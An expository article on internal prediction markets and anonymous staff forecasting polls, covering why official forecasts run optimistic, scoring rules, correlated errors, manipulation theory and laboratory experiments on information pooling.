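# Internal prediction markets and anonymous staff forecasting as checks on corporate optimism

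## How internal forecasting works and what it is meant to correct

Internal forecasting means asking an organisation's staff how likely future events are and collecting their answers without going through their managers. It takes two main forms. In a prediction market, staff trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and anyone can read a contract's price as a probability. In a forecasting poll, staff state probabilities directly and are scored for accuracy. Companies began running internal markets in the late 1990s, and more than a hundred had tried them by 2009, according to the economist Koleman Strumpf's introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (The Journal of Prediction Markets, 2009). At Google, 15,000 employees, about 8% of the workforce, had placed a bet on the company's second internal market by late 2022, according to Asterisk's *The Death and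 Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

A typical question concerns a deadline. Suppose a software company tells its staff that a product will ship by 30 June. Management's official forecast, meaning the estimate it plans on or reports, is a 90% chance of meeting that date, so the marketing department books the launch and the sales staff promise the date to customers. But a tester can see that new bugs arrive faster than the team closes old ones, and an engineer knows that nobody has started on a component the product needs. In private, the staff would put the chance at 60% on average, and the company has no routine way to pass that estimate up to management.

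Strumpf traces the problem to the reason firms have hierarchies. Executives cannot read everything, so middle managers decide what to pass on, and they are most likely to withhold news that reflects badly on them. Employees below them have little reason to contradict a manager who may later punish them for it. A chief executive deciding whether to keep funding a research project therefore hears mostly from managers who gain if it continues. A market on the project's prospects gives front-line staff another way to share what they know, and Strumpf argues that they can use it without fear of reprisal as long as they trade anonymously.

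Companies that develop AI systems could ask their staff to forecast, for instance, whether a model will meet a safety standard by its release date. The forecasts could correct the company's optimism or repeat it, depending on where the optimism comes from.

### Why official forecasts run high

Some of the excess optimism arises when companies announce targets and people plan on them as if they were forecasts. Google advised its teams to set quarterly goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, according to *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of internal markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. A planner who treats such a goal as certain overestimates its chance of success by about 35 percentage points, even if the team that set it judged its chances correctly.

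Other optimism is sincere. Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the probability of outcomes that are good for oneself or one's employer. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that people choose employers partly because they are optimistic about them, and that belonging to an organisation may itself make people more optimistic about its prospects. Optimism can also reinforce itself within a group. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models people who feel the pleasure or dread of future events in advance, and who therefore choose how to interpret and recall public signals about those events. He uses the model to analyse collective denial of evidence that everyone can see. Employers may have little objection to optimism, since in theoretical work that Cowgill and Zitzewitz review, optimistic employees work harder and can be paid less.

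Strategic optimism, by contrast, means stating a rosier forecast than one believes in order to influence others. A manager whose budget depends on the project has an obvious motive to do this. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has worked on prediction markets for decades, adds a less obvious one in his slides on Microsoft's experience, *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007). He observes that people give completion dates that are too early and, citing research on software estimation, says that bosses like software managers who do so because an early date "signals ability". On that account, a manager who gives an honest date looks less able until the deadline passes.

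Sincere and strategic forecasts look identical from outside. When Google's markets proved too optimistic, Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not tell from the prices alone which kind they were seeing. The two need different remedies. Anonymity and a reward for accuracy may persuade a strategic optimist to reveal a lower number, but they give a sincere optimist, who already reports what they believe, nothing further to reveal.

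Even staff who only want their work assessed fairly can add to the distortion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that whenever a firm judges performance subjectively, its need to motivate employees gives them an incentive to agree with the boss. Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to know some quantity, such as the number of weeks of testing a product requires. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the better her estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own and wants to reward effort, but nobody will ever learn the true number. He can judge her estimate only against his own, so he pays her according to how close the two are.

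The employee's incentives change if she can find out what the boss thinks. Her investigation points to nine weeks, but she gathers from a remark in a meeting that he expects four. Reporting nine would make her work look poor, while reporting five would make her look competent. She therefore gains more from studying the boss than from studying the product, and he gets back a version of the opinion he started with. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the pull towards conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

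In the model, conformity produces optimism only when the people at the top are already optimistic. It then makes their view look as if others had confirmed it independently. A pessimistic boss would receive pessimistic reports, and nothing in the model makes the boss's opinion too high.

Hanson thinks that Prendergast's model misses something about real yes men. In the model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, because revealing it destroys the value of the employee's report, but real bosses of yes men usually make their views plain. Hanson suggests that a manager's own boss judges him by whether his subordinates agree with him, so the manager gains by making sure they know which answer he wants. Hanson offers this as conjecture, without data, but it would explain optimism that survives several layers of management.

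Prendergast's result depends on the truth never coming out. But once a product's deadline passes, everybody knows whether it shipped. Prediction markets and forecasting polls can therefore reward employees for how close their forecasts come to the outcome, regardless of the boss's opinion. When nobody can observe the outcome, or it lies decades away, employees are again judged by how closely they agree with the boss.

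### Contracts and prices

The simplest contract pays 1 point if the product ships by 30 June and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 0.60, an employee who thinks the chance is 75% can buy it and expect to gain 0.15, while one who thinks the chance is 40% can sell it and expect to gain 0.20. Their trades move the price until neither side sees an easy profit. Reading the resulting price as a probability is a convenient approximation. The online textbook chapter *Prediction markets* notes, following the economist Charles Manski, that the price also depends on how much traders can stake and how they feel about risk, so it need not equal their average belief.

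Other contracts forecast quantities. Ford's sales markets used a contract whose value rose in proportion to the number of vehicles sold in a week. Google usually split a quantity, such as the number of Gmail users, into five ranges and issued a contract for each, so the prices showed how likely traders thought each range was.

Every contract needs resolution criteria, a written rule for how the question will be decided, by what date and by whom. "Ships by 30 June" is incomplete because it leaves open whether a release to ten pilot customers counts, and whether the project manager or someone with no interest in the result decides. A conditional question counts only if another event happens first. For example, the organisers might ask whether customers will report a serious fault by September if the company keeps the June date. If the company moves the date, the organisers cancel the bets and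 return the stakes.

Participants can trade with each other through a double auction, as on a stock exchange. Buyers post the prices they would pay, sellers post the prices they would accept, and a trade occurs when the two meet. In Google's market, which worked this way, participants could exchange one unit of play money for a full set of contracts covering every outcome, then sell the ones they thought overpriced. A double auction needs many participants. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes the case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. The others have no reason to trade with someone better informed, since whatever that person gains they must lose, so the information isn't shared. This situation is common inside a company, where perhaps four people understand why a component is late.

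### One trade with an automated market maker

Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, which is software that always offers to trade and moves the price by a formula. Ford and Koch used a commercial version of it, and Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, describe the one that they ran at Microsoft. The formula comes from his logarithmic market scoring rule. A participant changes the current probability to a new one, and when the outcome arrives the participant receives

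reward = b × ln(new probability of what happened ÷ old probability of what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a scale that the organisers choose. A negative reward is a loss.

Take b = 100 and an opening price of 90% for "on time". An engineer who believes the chance is 60% moves the price to 60%. If the product is late, the probability of what happened has gone from 10% to 40%, and she earns 100 × ln(4), about 139 points. If the product is on time, the probability of what happened has gone from 90% to 60%, and she loses about 41. By her own estimate she faces a 40% chance of the gain and a 60% chance of the loss, so she expects to come out about 31 points ahead. She would do worse on average by stopping short of her real belief or by overshooting it:

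| She moves "on time" from 90% to | If on time | If late | Expected, if she believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −25 | +110 | +29 |
| 60% | −41 | +139 | +31 |
| 50% | −59 | +161 | +29 |

A scoring rule is called proper if people get their highest expected score by stating what they believe. On the screen, the same trade looks like an ordinary purchase. The engineer buys about 179 contracts that each pay 1 point if the product is late. The price climbs as she buys, from roughly 0.10 points for the first contract to roughly 0.40 for the last, and she pays 41 points in total.

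The rule also penalizes people for misstating their beliefs. A manager who privately agrees with the engineer but pushes the market from 60% back up to 90% to protect the project would expect to lose 31 points. Whether that deters him depends on what points are worth. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, between $25 and $100 for each active trader, and Koch offered no money. Such sums are small compared with a bonus or a team's budget. In theory, the main protection is that other participants who notice the price is too high can profit by moving it back down, but this works only if such participants exist and are paying attention.

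The sponsor funds the winnings, but each participant in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor owes only for the move from the opening price to the last one. If a second employee moves "on time" from 60% to 35% and the product is late, the two traders together earn about 187 points, the same as a single trader would have earned by moving it from 90% to 35%. The sponsor can lose at most about 230 points in this market, if the price of "late" climbs from 10% to near certainty and the product is late.

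Berg and Proebsting found it hard to choose b. If b is low, the price swings wildly on every trade, and if it is high, people get frustrated because the price hardly moves. Their rule of thumb was to decide how large a one-sided bet should move the price to 99%. For a bet of 1,000 points in a two-outcome market that opens at 50%, b is about 256.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz warn that prices can stay biased towards the opening price when few people take part. A market that opens at the official forecast of 90% and attracts three traders may close at 85%, and a reader could mistake low participation for staff agreement with the forecast.

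Prizes can also cause harm. Berg and Proebsting caution against rewarding only the top few traders, because that encourages traders to make long-shot bets that do not reflect their beliefs. Google and Ford converted winnings into raffle tickets so that each extra point was worth the same. Strumpf mentions that an employee who has bet against a project might sabotage it, and causing a delay is much easier than preventing one.

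### Forecasting polls and the Brier score

A forecasting poll involves no trading. Each participant enters a probability, the organisers combine the entries, usually by averaging them, and everyone receives a score once the outcome is known. The common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published the rule in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If a product ships late, a 90% forecast that it would ship on time scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it ships on time, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. This rule is also proper, so someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a better score from saying so (0.24) than from repeating the official 90% (0.33).

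Unlike an auction, a poll works with a single respondent, but combining several people's answers is difficult. Hanson calls the literature on merging different people's probabilities mostly discouraging, because methods that look reasonable conflict with one another. A simple average gives an engineer who knows about a missing component the same weight as a colleague who has only read the company newsletter. In a market, participants see the current estimate and decide whether they know enough to move it.

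A single project's score reveals little, since a product with a 90% chance of shipping on time will still be late one time in ten. The important measure is calibration over many questions, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If staff forecasts are well calibrated, about 60% of the projects given a 60% chance of finishing on time should do so.

### The reporting gap and the shared error

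Suppose the company runs many projects like the June release. Management forecasts a 90% chance that each will finish on time, the staff forecast averages 60%, and 35% of the projects finish on time. The official forecast is then 55 points too high. It exceeds the staff forecast by 30 points, and the staff forecast exceeds the actual rate by the other 25.

Suppose the official forecast gives an outcome a 90% chance, staff privately give it 60% on average, and such outcomes actually happen 35% of the time. The 30-point difference between the official and staff forecasts is the reporting gap. The 25-point difference between the staff forecast and the actual frequency is the shared error. Honest staff forecasts reveal the reporting gap but still contain the shared error.

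How much internal forecasting can correct depends on the size of these two numbers. A staff average of 40% would have exposed 50 of the 55 points and given management nearly everything it needed. An average of 85% would have exposed only 5 and reproduced the other 50, and management would have taken its staff's agreement as confirmation. Either result could occur at companies with the same managers, software and record of late projects.

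If employees err independently, some too high and some too low, their mistakes largely cancel in the average. But people who have sat through the same demonstrations and hope for the same bonus tend to err in the same direction. Averaging does not remove these correlated errors, so a larger crowd does not necessarily help. A panel of outside forecasters with no financial stake in the organisation offers some check on the shared error before the outcomes are known, though its members lack the insiders' knowledge and may have blind spots of their own.

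The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, can hide an error that the official and staff forecasts share. If 35% of projects finish on time, an official forecast of 90% for every project scores 0.53 on average, a staff forecast of 60% scores 0.29, and a forecast of 35% scores 0.23, where lower is better. The staff forecast removes about four-fifths of the avoidable error on this measure, because squaring penalises big misses most heavily, but it is still 25 percentage points too high. A market can therefore score much better than the official forecast and still mislead anyone who plans on its price.

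### Names, codes and anonymity

The example assumes that staff enter what they privately expect. If they shade their answers towards the official figure, so that the poll average is 75% when the private average is 60%, the poll misses half of the reporting gap and makes staff look more overoptimistic than they are. How far they shade their answers may depend on who can see their names.

In named forecasting, colleagues or managers can see who said what. This lets the company praise good forecasters, as Koch did by publicising its most successful traders, but forecasters still risk reprisal. Pseudonymous forecasting attaches each person's answers to a lasting code, which allows scoring over time while hiding the name. In fully anonymous forecasting, nothing links one answer to the next, so the organisers cannot score individuals, give more weight to those with good records or pay them for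 being right. The chapter *Prediction markets* suggests that anonymous trading may reduce distortions caused by career worries, but lists the loss of accountability and a possible fall in participation as drawbacks. A code also protects people less in a small team. If only four employees know about the missing component, a large bet against the deadline on the day they learn of it limits suspicion to those four.

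## What theory says a crowd of insiders can and cannot correct

The case for asking staff rather than managers goes back to Hayek's objection to central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge a planner needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The people who know these things cannot easily pass them upwards, because statistics lump together items whose differences may matter for the decision.

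Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem. In his example, if someone finds a new use for tin or a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it rose. In the same way, the tester who sees bugs piling up and the engineer who knows about the missing component can each sell the "on time" contract without writing a memo or persuading a manager.

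Tin users can respond to a price change without knowing the reason for it, but a manager who sees the chance of a June release fall from 90% to 60% needs to know why, because a shortage of testers and a missing component call for different responses. Hayek also did not prove that a price reflects everything people know.

### When a price pools everything traders know

The economist Sanford Grossman gave such a proof in 1976 for a simplified market. *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations* (Qin and Hu, 2006) restates his model. Traders buy an asset whose payoff nobody knows yet, and each receives a private signal equal to the true payoff plus a random error. In equilibrium, the price depends on the signals only through their average, so anyone who understands the market can infer that average from the price. The average contains everything the signals jointly reveal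 about the payoff, so a trader who has seen the price learns nothing more from their own signal.

The proof holds only if traders start from the same beliefs about the payoff and each acts as if their own trades were too small to move the price. Their willingness to take a given risk must not change with their wealth, a condition economists call constant absolute risk aversion. The errors in their signals must also average zero and be unrelated to one another.

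Gale and Stiglitz (1989), in *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*, showed that whether a price reveals what traders collectively know depends on their attitudes to risk. In their model, farmers who each know the size of their own crop trade in a futures market. If one farmer's crop grows by a tonne and another's shrinks by a tonne, the total harvest is unchanged, so a price that reveals the total should not move. The price stays the same only if the first farmer's extra selling exactly matches the second's reduction, and Gale and Stiglitz proved that this holds in general only for two narrow families of risk preferences. Otherwise the price depends partly on who holds the information. In a company, the same news about a late component could move the price a lot if a trader who is willing to take risks has it, and very little if a cautious one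 does.

The condition on errors matters more for optimism. Suppose the asset pays out according to a product's first-month sales, in thousands, and the traders' initial uncertainty is as large as the error in one signal. In Grossman's model, a trader who has seen the price gives the starting belief a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of informed traders, and the average signal the rest. If everyone starts out 20 too high but the signals are unbiased, four informed traders cut the excess to 4, and 99 cut it to 0.2. If instead the starting belief is right but every signal is 20 too high, because everyone watched the same flattering demonstration, the final estimate is 16 too high with four informed traders and 19.8 too high with 99. Adding traders reduces the error from an optimistic starting belief, but it also gives more weight to any bias their signals share.

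### Why shared errors survive averaging

A forecasting poll has the same weakness, and a short calculation gives its size. Let n people make forecasts, each with an error that averages zero over many questions and has variance s², so that s is the typical size of one person's error. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s². Taking the mean divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

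variance of the mean = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) ÷ n² = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

As n grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks towards zero and the first stays constant. If 500 employees' individual forecasts typically miss by 20 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their mean forecast is 400 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 500), or about 121, so the mean typically misses by about 11 points. The mean forecast of about three equally skilled people with unrelated errors would be as accurate. If the 500 employees had unrelated errors, their mean would typically miss by less than 1 point.

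| Number of forecasters | Typical error of the mean, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 forecasters to 500 improves the mean by about half a point. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for information sources in general, a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly.

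A manager cannot easily detect correlated errors by looking at the forecasts. If the errors were unrelated, the 500 forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 17 points, which still looks like healthy disagreement. An analyst who used the usual formula for the standard error of an average, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 500, would report about three-quarters of a point for an average that typically misses by 11 points.

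One outsider can help more than many extra insiders. Suppose an outside forecaster also typically misses by 20 points, but for unrelated reasons. Giving that forecast about a quarter of the weight and the staff mean the rest reduces the typical error from 11.0 to 9.6 points. Adding more employees could never reduce it below 10.95. Even an outsider who typically misses by 30 points would reduce it to 10.3, if given a smaller weight. These figures assume that the outsider's errors are unrelated to the staff's. The improvement would be smaller if both had read the same news and believed the same published results.

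The errors discussed so far average zero across projects, with staff jointly too hopeful about one project and too gloomy about the next. Averaging forecasts does not reduce a bias that always runs the same way, however correlated the staff's other errors are. If 500 employees all have the 25-point bias of the earlier example and their other errors are unrelated, their mean forecast still misses by 25 points. If those other errors have a correlation of 0.3, the mean typically misses by about 27 points.

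However, a constant bias is easier to correct afterwards. Once 50 projects have finished, the company can see, for example, that outcomes forecast at 60% happened about 35% of the time, and adjust the next forecast. It cannot do this for errors that change direction from one project to another, and it cannot measure the bias for a type of event that has never happened.

### What hiring for a shared belief does

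A second piece of algebra separates how wrong people are from how much they disagree. Each person's error equals their distance from the crowd's mean plus the mean's own error. Squaring this and averaging over everyone leaves only the two squared terms, because the distances from the mean add up to zero and cancel the cross-term. Rearranged, the result is:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

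Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. The identity holds exactly for any set of numbers. Suppose four employees put the chance of finishing on time at 40%, 50%, 70% and 80%, and the actual rate is 35%. Their average squared error is 875 and their diversity is 250. The crowd's forecast, the mean of 60%, misses by 25 points, so its squared error is 625, which equals 875 minus 250.

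Now suppose the company recruits people who believe in its plans, and the two doubters leave. Cowgill and Zitzewitz noted that employees may select themselves this way without recruiters' help.

| Staff forecasts | Mean | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 70, 80 | 60 | 875 | 250 | 625 |
| 70, 70, 80, 80 | 75 | 1,625 | 25 | 1,600 |
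| 55, 60, 60, 65 | 60 | 637.5 | 12.5 | 625 |

In the second row, believers replace the doubters. Individual forecasts are further from the truth, and there is less disagreement to offset their errors, so the crowd's miss grows from 25 points to 40. In the third row, the company has hired people whose forecasts are near the old average. Individual error and diversity fall by the same amount, so the crowd still misses by 25 points.

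Diversity has no value by itself. Someone who answers at random raises the diversity term but usually raises individual error by more, and a workforce hired for a belief that happens to be correct will forecast well despite its uniformity. Management can measure diversity on the day of the poll but must wait for the outcomes to measure error. Until then, it cannot tell from a narrow spread of answers whether staff share a correct belief or a mistake.

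### Whether biased traders attract informed ones

Unlike polls, markets may encourage people to find out more, because traders can profit from correcting a wrong price. But it is a puzzle why anyone would trade on information or pay to collect it.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, start with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop and wonders whether to speculate on it. They conclude that if everyone reasons correctly and trades only to profit from what they know, nobody should accept the trader's offer. This extends the earlier problem with double auctions to markets of any design. Grossman noticed a related paradox in his own model. When the price reveals all the information traders have, nobody has a reason to pay for information, since they can read it from the price for free. But if nobody collects information, the price reveals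 nothing, and information becomes worth collecting again. Qin and Hu argue that the problem is worse than Grossman thought, because in his model no trader gains from becoming informed, even when the information is free and nobody else has it.

Trading for reasons unrelated to information, which economists call noise, gives other traders a reason to pay for information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which noise hides part of what informed traders know, so they can earn back the cost of learning it. More noise makes the price less informative at first, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the price as informative as before.

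*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) applies this reasoning to someone who wants to mislead the people reading the price. It starts from a standard model in which some traders have information, others trade at random, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders. It then adds a manipulator with a target price, whose dislike of missing it grows as the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other traders know that the manipulator may be there but are unsure of the target.

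Suppose a project's managers want "on time" to trade high, and everyone expects their buying to add 30 points. The other traders allow for this, so a push of that size has no effect on the price. If the managers push by 40, the price ends up 10 points too high, and if they push by 20, it ends up 10 points too low. A tester who knows the project's real state can profit by correcting either error. When the managers are less predictable, that knowledge is worth more, so people put more effort into acquiring it. In Hanson and Oprea's model, greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

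Cowgill and Zitzewitz extend the logic to sincerely biased traders, whose mistakes also create profits for anyone better informed. On this argument, optimists' losses in a company market would reward the better-informed traders who make its prices more accurate.

Whether traders correct an inflated price depends largely on who can enter the market. In his post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson attaches the condition "if most anyone can play" and refers to markets that use real money. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, a 2004 working paper by Hanson and Oprea, assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and can work to become informed. A company market may offer only play money or small prizes, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that firms often restrict participation on strategic topics to keep them confidential. That excludes outsiders who would otherwise trade against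 an inflated price.

Employees who share the bias are poor substitutes for those outsiders, because they see little profit in correcting it. In the earlier example of an automated market maker with a scale of 100 points, suppose the price of "on time" is 90% and the real chance is 35%. Someone who knows the real chance expects to earn about 89 points by moving the price there. An engineer who believes the chance is 60% expects to earn about 31 points by moving the price to 60%, and a hopeful colleague who believes it is 85% expects to earn only about 1 point, which gives them little reason to trade. The colleague also has no reason to discount other people's optimism, since it seems justified, whereas Hanson and Oprea's traders could cancel out the manipulator's average push only because they knew about it.

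Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that markets become thin when traders hold nearly identical beliefs, because they have little to trade on. An internal market in a company full of optimists may therefore be thin as well as biased.

Staff also have interests outside the market, such as shares in the company or a budget that depends on the forecast. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, studied traders who stand to gain from the decision that a forecast influences. Such interests can distort prices and make participants distrust one another's trades. Colleagues who suspect a motive then give too little weight to an honest purchase by a well-informed project manager. In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined manipulators with enough money could destroy a market's ability to forecast.

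Companies that cannot admit outsiders may still be able to correct a shared bias. In a model of election markets by the economist Christoph Siemroth, traders begin with systematically biased opinions, but the stakes lead some of them to gather information, and those who invest more have more influence on the price. A few well-funded traders can then move it in the right direction. This could work for a product deadline, where a doubtful employee can check the list of open bugs. It would help less if the staff had no further evidence to gather, or if they would all interpret new evidence in the same hopeful way.

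### Betting on a result that traders can change

Employees can also change the outcome they are betting on. A tester who has bet against a project finishing on time can delay it by repeating a week of tests. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) formally analyzed this problem in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, using the timely completion of a corporate project as their example, and believed they were the first to do so.

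Traders in their model have different initial beliefs and some private information. Each chooses how much to bet and how much effort to put into making the event more or less likely. Each additional shift in the likelihood takes more effort than the last. Traders try to bring about the outcome they bet on, so those on opposite sides work against each other and waste part of their effort.

The two sides' efforts do not usually cancel out, however. If two traders are equally risk-averse, the net push is towards the outcome with the lower market price. Each trader pushes until the cost of a little more effort matches the gain, which in the model is proportional to the gap between the trader's own probability and the price. Suppose a contract that pays out if a system fails a safety test is trading at 20%. If one trader believes the chance of failure is 40%, the equilibrium price implies that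 the other believes it is about 9%. Their gaps are 20 and 11 points, so if the cost of effort rises with its square, the trader betting on failure pushes nearly twice as hard as the other. The net push never becomes strong enough to lift the price above 50%, but it does make failure more likely than it would be without the market.

A market would price most safety failures well below 50%, so the model implies an incentive to cause them rather than prevent them. The model also assumes that causing an event is as hard as preventing it. Causing a safety failure is usually easier, as with the project delays that Strumpf mentions. An employee may only have to leave a known fault unreported until the contract pays out.

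The traders in the model, however, have no stake in the outcome apart from their bets. Real employees may lose their jobs, the value of their shares or their reputation if a product fails, and most would not endanger anyone for a $100 prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen left the question of how much manipulation occurs in practice to later research. Still, larger prizes encourage informed traders to correct an optimistic price, but also give everyone who bets on a failure more reason to want one.

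A forecasting poll can reduce the conflict. Suppose a market prices a failure at 5% and an employee raises it to 20%. With the same automated market maker, she gains 139 points if the failure happens and loses 17 if it does not, so she benefits from the failure she warned about. In a poll that scores each person separately by the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, a 20% forecast earns 0.64 if the failure happens and 0.04 if it does not. She can therefore give the same warning and benefit when nothing goes wrong. This advantage disappears if the organisers give prizes for beating the average forecast, because someone who said 20% when colleagues said 5% then wins only if the failure occurs. Everyone who gave a failure less than a 50% chance also scores better if nobody records it, which is a reason to have someone outside the poll decide whether it happened.

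## Controlled experiments on markets, crowds and wishful thinking

Experimenters who study markets have an advantage over companies because they decide what each trader knows. They can therefore calculate the price that would reflect all of that knowledge and compare it with the price traders reach.

### Pooling scattered clues

The economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder began in 1982 with an easy case, in which some traders knew what an asset would pay and the rest did not. Trading spread the insiders' knowledge to everyone else. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1983; journal version 1988) covers a harder case, in which nobody knew the answer but the traders could have worked it out together. Students in Chicago, Pasadena and Ahmedabad traded certificates in eleven markets of eight or twelve people. A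 certificate's payout depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenters had drawn. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z.

*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) describes how traders can infer an asset's value from each other's behaviour. Suppose a certificate is worth 50, 240 or 490 units, each equally likely, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it is not 240 expect 270 on average, and those who know it is not 490 expect 145. Anyone who knew it was not 50 would expect 365. When nobody offers to buy at prices between 270 and 365, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody holds the "not 50" clue, so the value must be 50. If traders ignore what others' behaviour reveals, the price settles at about 270, more than five times the true value.

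Plott and Sunder's traders came close to the right price either when a single certificate paid every holder the same amount or when each state had its own contract. They pooled almost none of their information when a single certificate paid different people different amounts. In that market, traders could not tell whether a high bid came from someone with good news or from someone to whom the certificate was worth more. Employees who watch a colleague buy "on time" have much the same difficulty if the colleague's bonus depends on the launch.

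The successes came from only five markets. Corgnet and colleagues repeated those five with 144 students at Chapman University in California, using the same draws and hand-run auctions and collecting four times as much data. In one market, the contract for state X should have traded at 230 whenever X was the true state. In the three periods when X was true, it averaged 170, 215 and 215 in the original experiment but 88, 107 and 98 in the replication. In the other six periods the contract was worthless, yet the replication's traders paid between 52 and 84 for it on average. Their prices were higher when X was true, but still less than half of 230. Traders who came back for a second session did no better.

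The same team then looked for a design that would work. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) found good evidence of pooling when they combined both helpful features, so that each outcome had its own contract and each contract paid every holder the same. Most contracts in company markets already have both features. But in all these experiments, the combined clues were enough to settle the answer. The replication paper cites an experiment by Page and Siemroth in which the clues left some uncertainty even when combined, and there the market failed to pool them. A company's staff are usually in that position, since they could not be sure of a launch date even if they all shared everything they knew.

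A more recent experiment shows that a few well-informed people may do little to shift a price. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (2026), put 440 participants in Milan into 40 markets of eleven. In each period a computer chose one of four urns, containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid 100 if most of the marbles were blue. Each trader received a different number within five of the true count of blue marbles. When the urn held 47, four traders could be certain that blue was not the majority, two should have put the chance that it was at a third, and the other five learned nothing useful. Those beliefs average 29%, although the contract was worth nothing.

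At least two traders knew the answer in every period. But in the markets that used a double auction, the closing price was nearer to the average belief than to the truth 90% of the time, and in 22% of periods it was on the wrong side of 50. Each trader had the same limited sum to trade with, so being certain gave a trader no extra influence. Participants also stated their beliefs before and after trading, and these moved towards the price whether or not it was right. The beliefs of the traders with the best clues tended to move away from the truth. Similarly, an engineer who knows that nobody has started on a component could be less sure of the delay after trading than before. If the price roughly equals the average belief, it also contains any bias the traders share.

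### Traders who want to mislead

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, tested whether traders with a reason to inflate prices make a market less accurate. They ran a computerised market of the Plott and Sunder type, with one asset that paid everyone the same, and in some sessions gave half the traders an extra reward for higher prices. Those traders bid more, but prices were no less accurate than in sessions without the reward, because the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept an offer. This supports the theoretical argument that traders can allow for manipulation they expect. However, Corgnet and colleagues list this experiment among those that found substantial mispricing, so the prices that the manipulators failed to worsen were already imperfect.

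People who only read the price seem fairly hard to fool as well. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) asked outsiders with no information of their own to forecast an asset's value from its market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts considerably. When some traders stood to gain from what the outsiders concluded, they tried to move the price, but there was no evidence that the outsiders' forecasts became less accurate. This resistance has limits, since Deck, Lin and Porter found that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to forecast.

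Suspicion of manipulation can harm decisions even when nobody is manipulating the market. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants play managers who chose a policy after seeing a market price. The managers underused the price when the market contained manipulators, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies. A company may gain little from an accurate price if executives believe that the project team has been buying its own contract.

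*Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) studied traders who had no stake in the price itself but might earn more by hiding what they knew. Such traders can bluff, by first trading in the wrong direction and later profiting from the correction, or they can wait. Theory predicts more bluffing and waiting when information is complementary, meaning that two people's clues are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

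Suppose two teams have each built half of a product using one of two versions of a specification, and the halves work together only if the versions match. Each team had a 60% chance of using version 1, independently of the other, so an outsider would put the chance of a match at 52%. A team that used version 1 would put it at 60%. If that team trades first and moves the price to 60%, it expects to earn about 1 point from an automated market maker on a scale of 100 points. The other team can then infer from the rise which version the first team used and move the price to 0% or 100%, earning about 67 points on average, so each team does better by letting the other go first.

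Jian and Sami found that complementary information did slow the market down when participants traded in a fixed order. Traders delayed more but did not bluff more. The theory's predictions failed when participants could trade whenever they liked, as they would in most company markets. Fixed-order markets also pooled information more accurately overall. It made no significant difference whether people typed in probabilities or bought and sold contracts.

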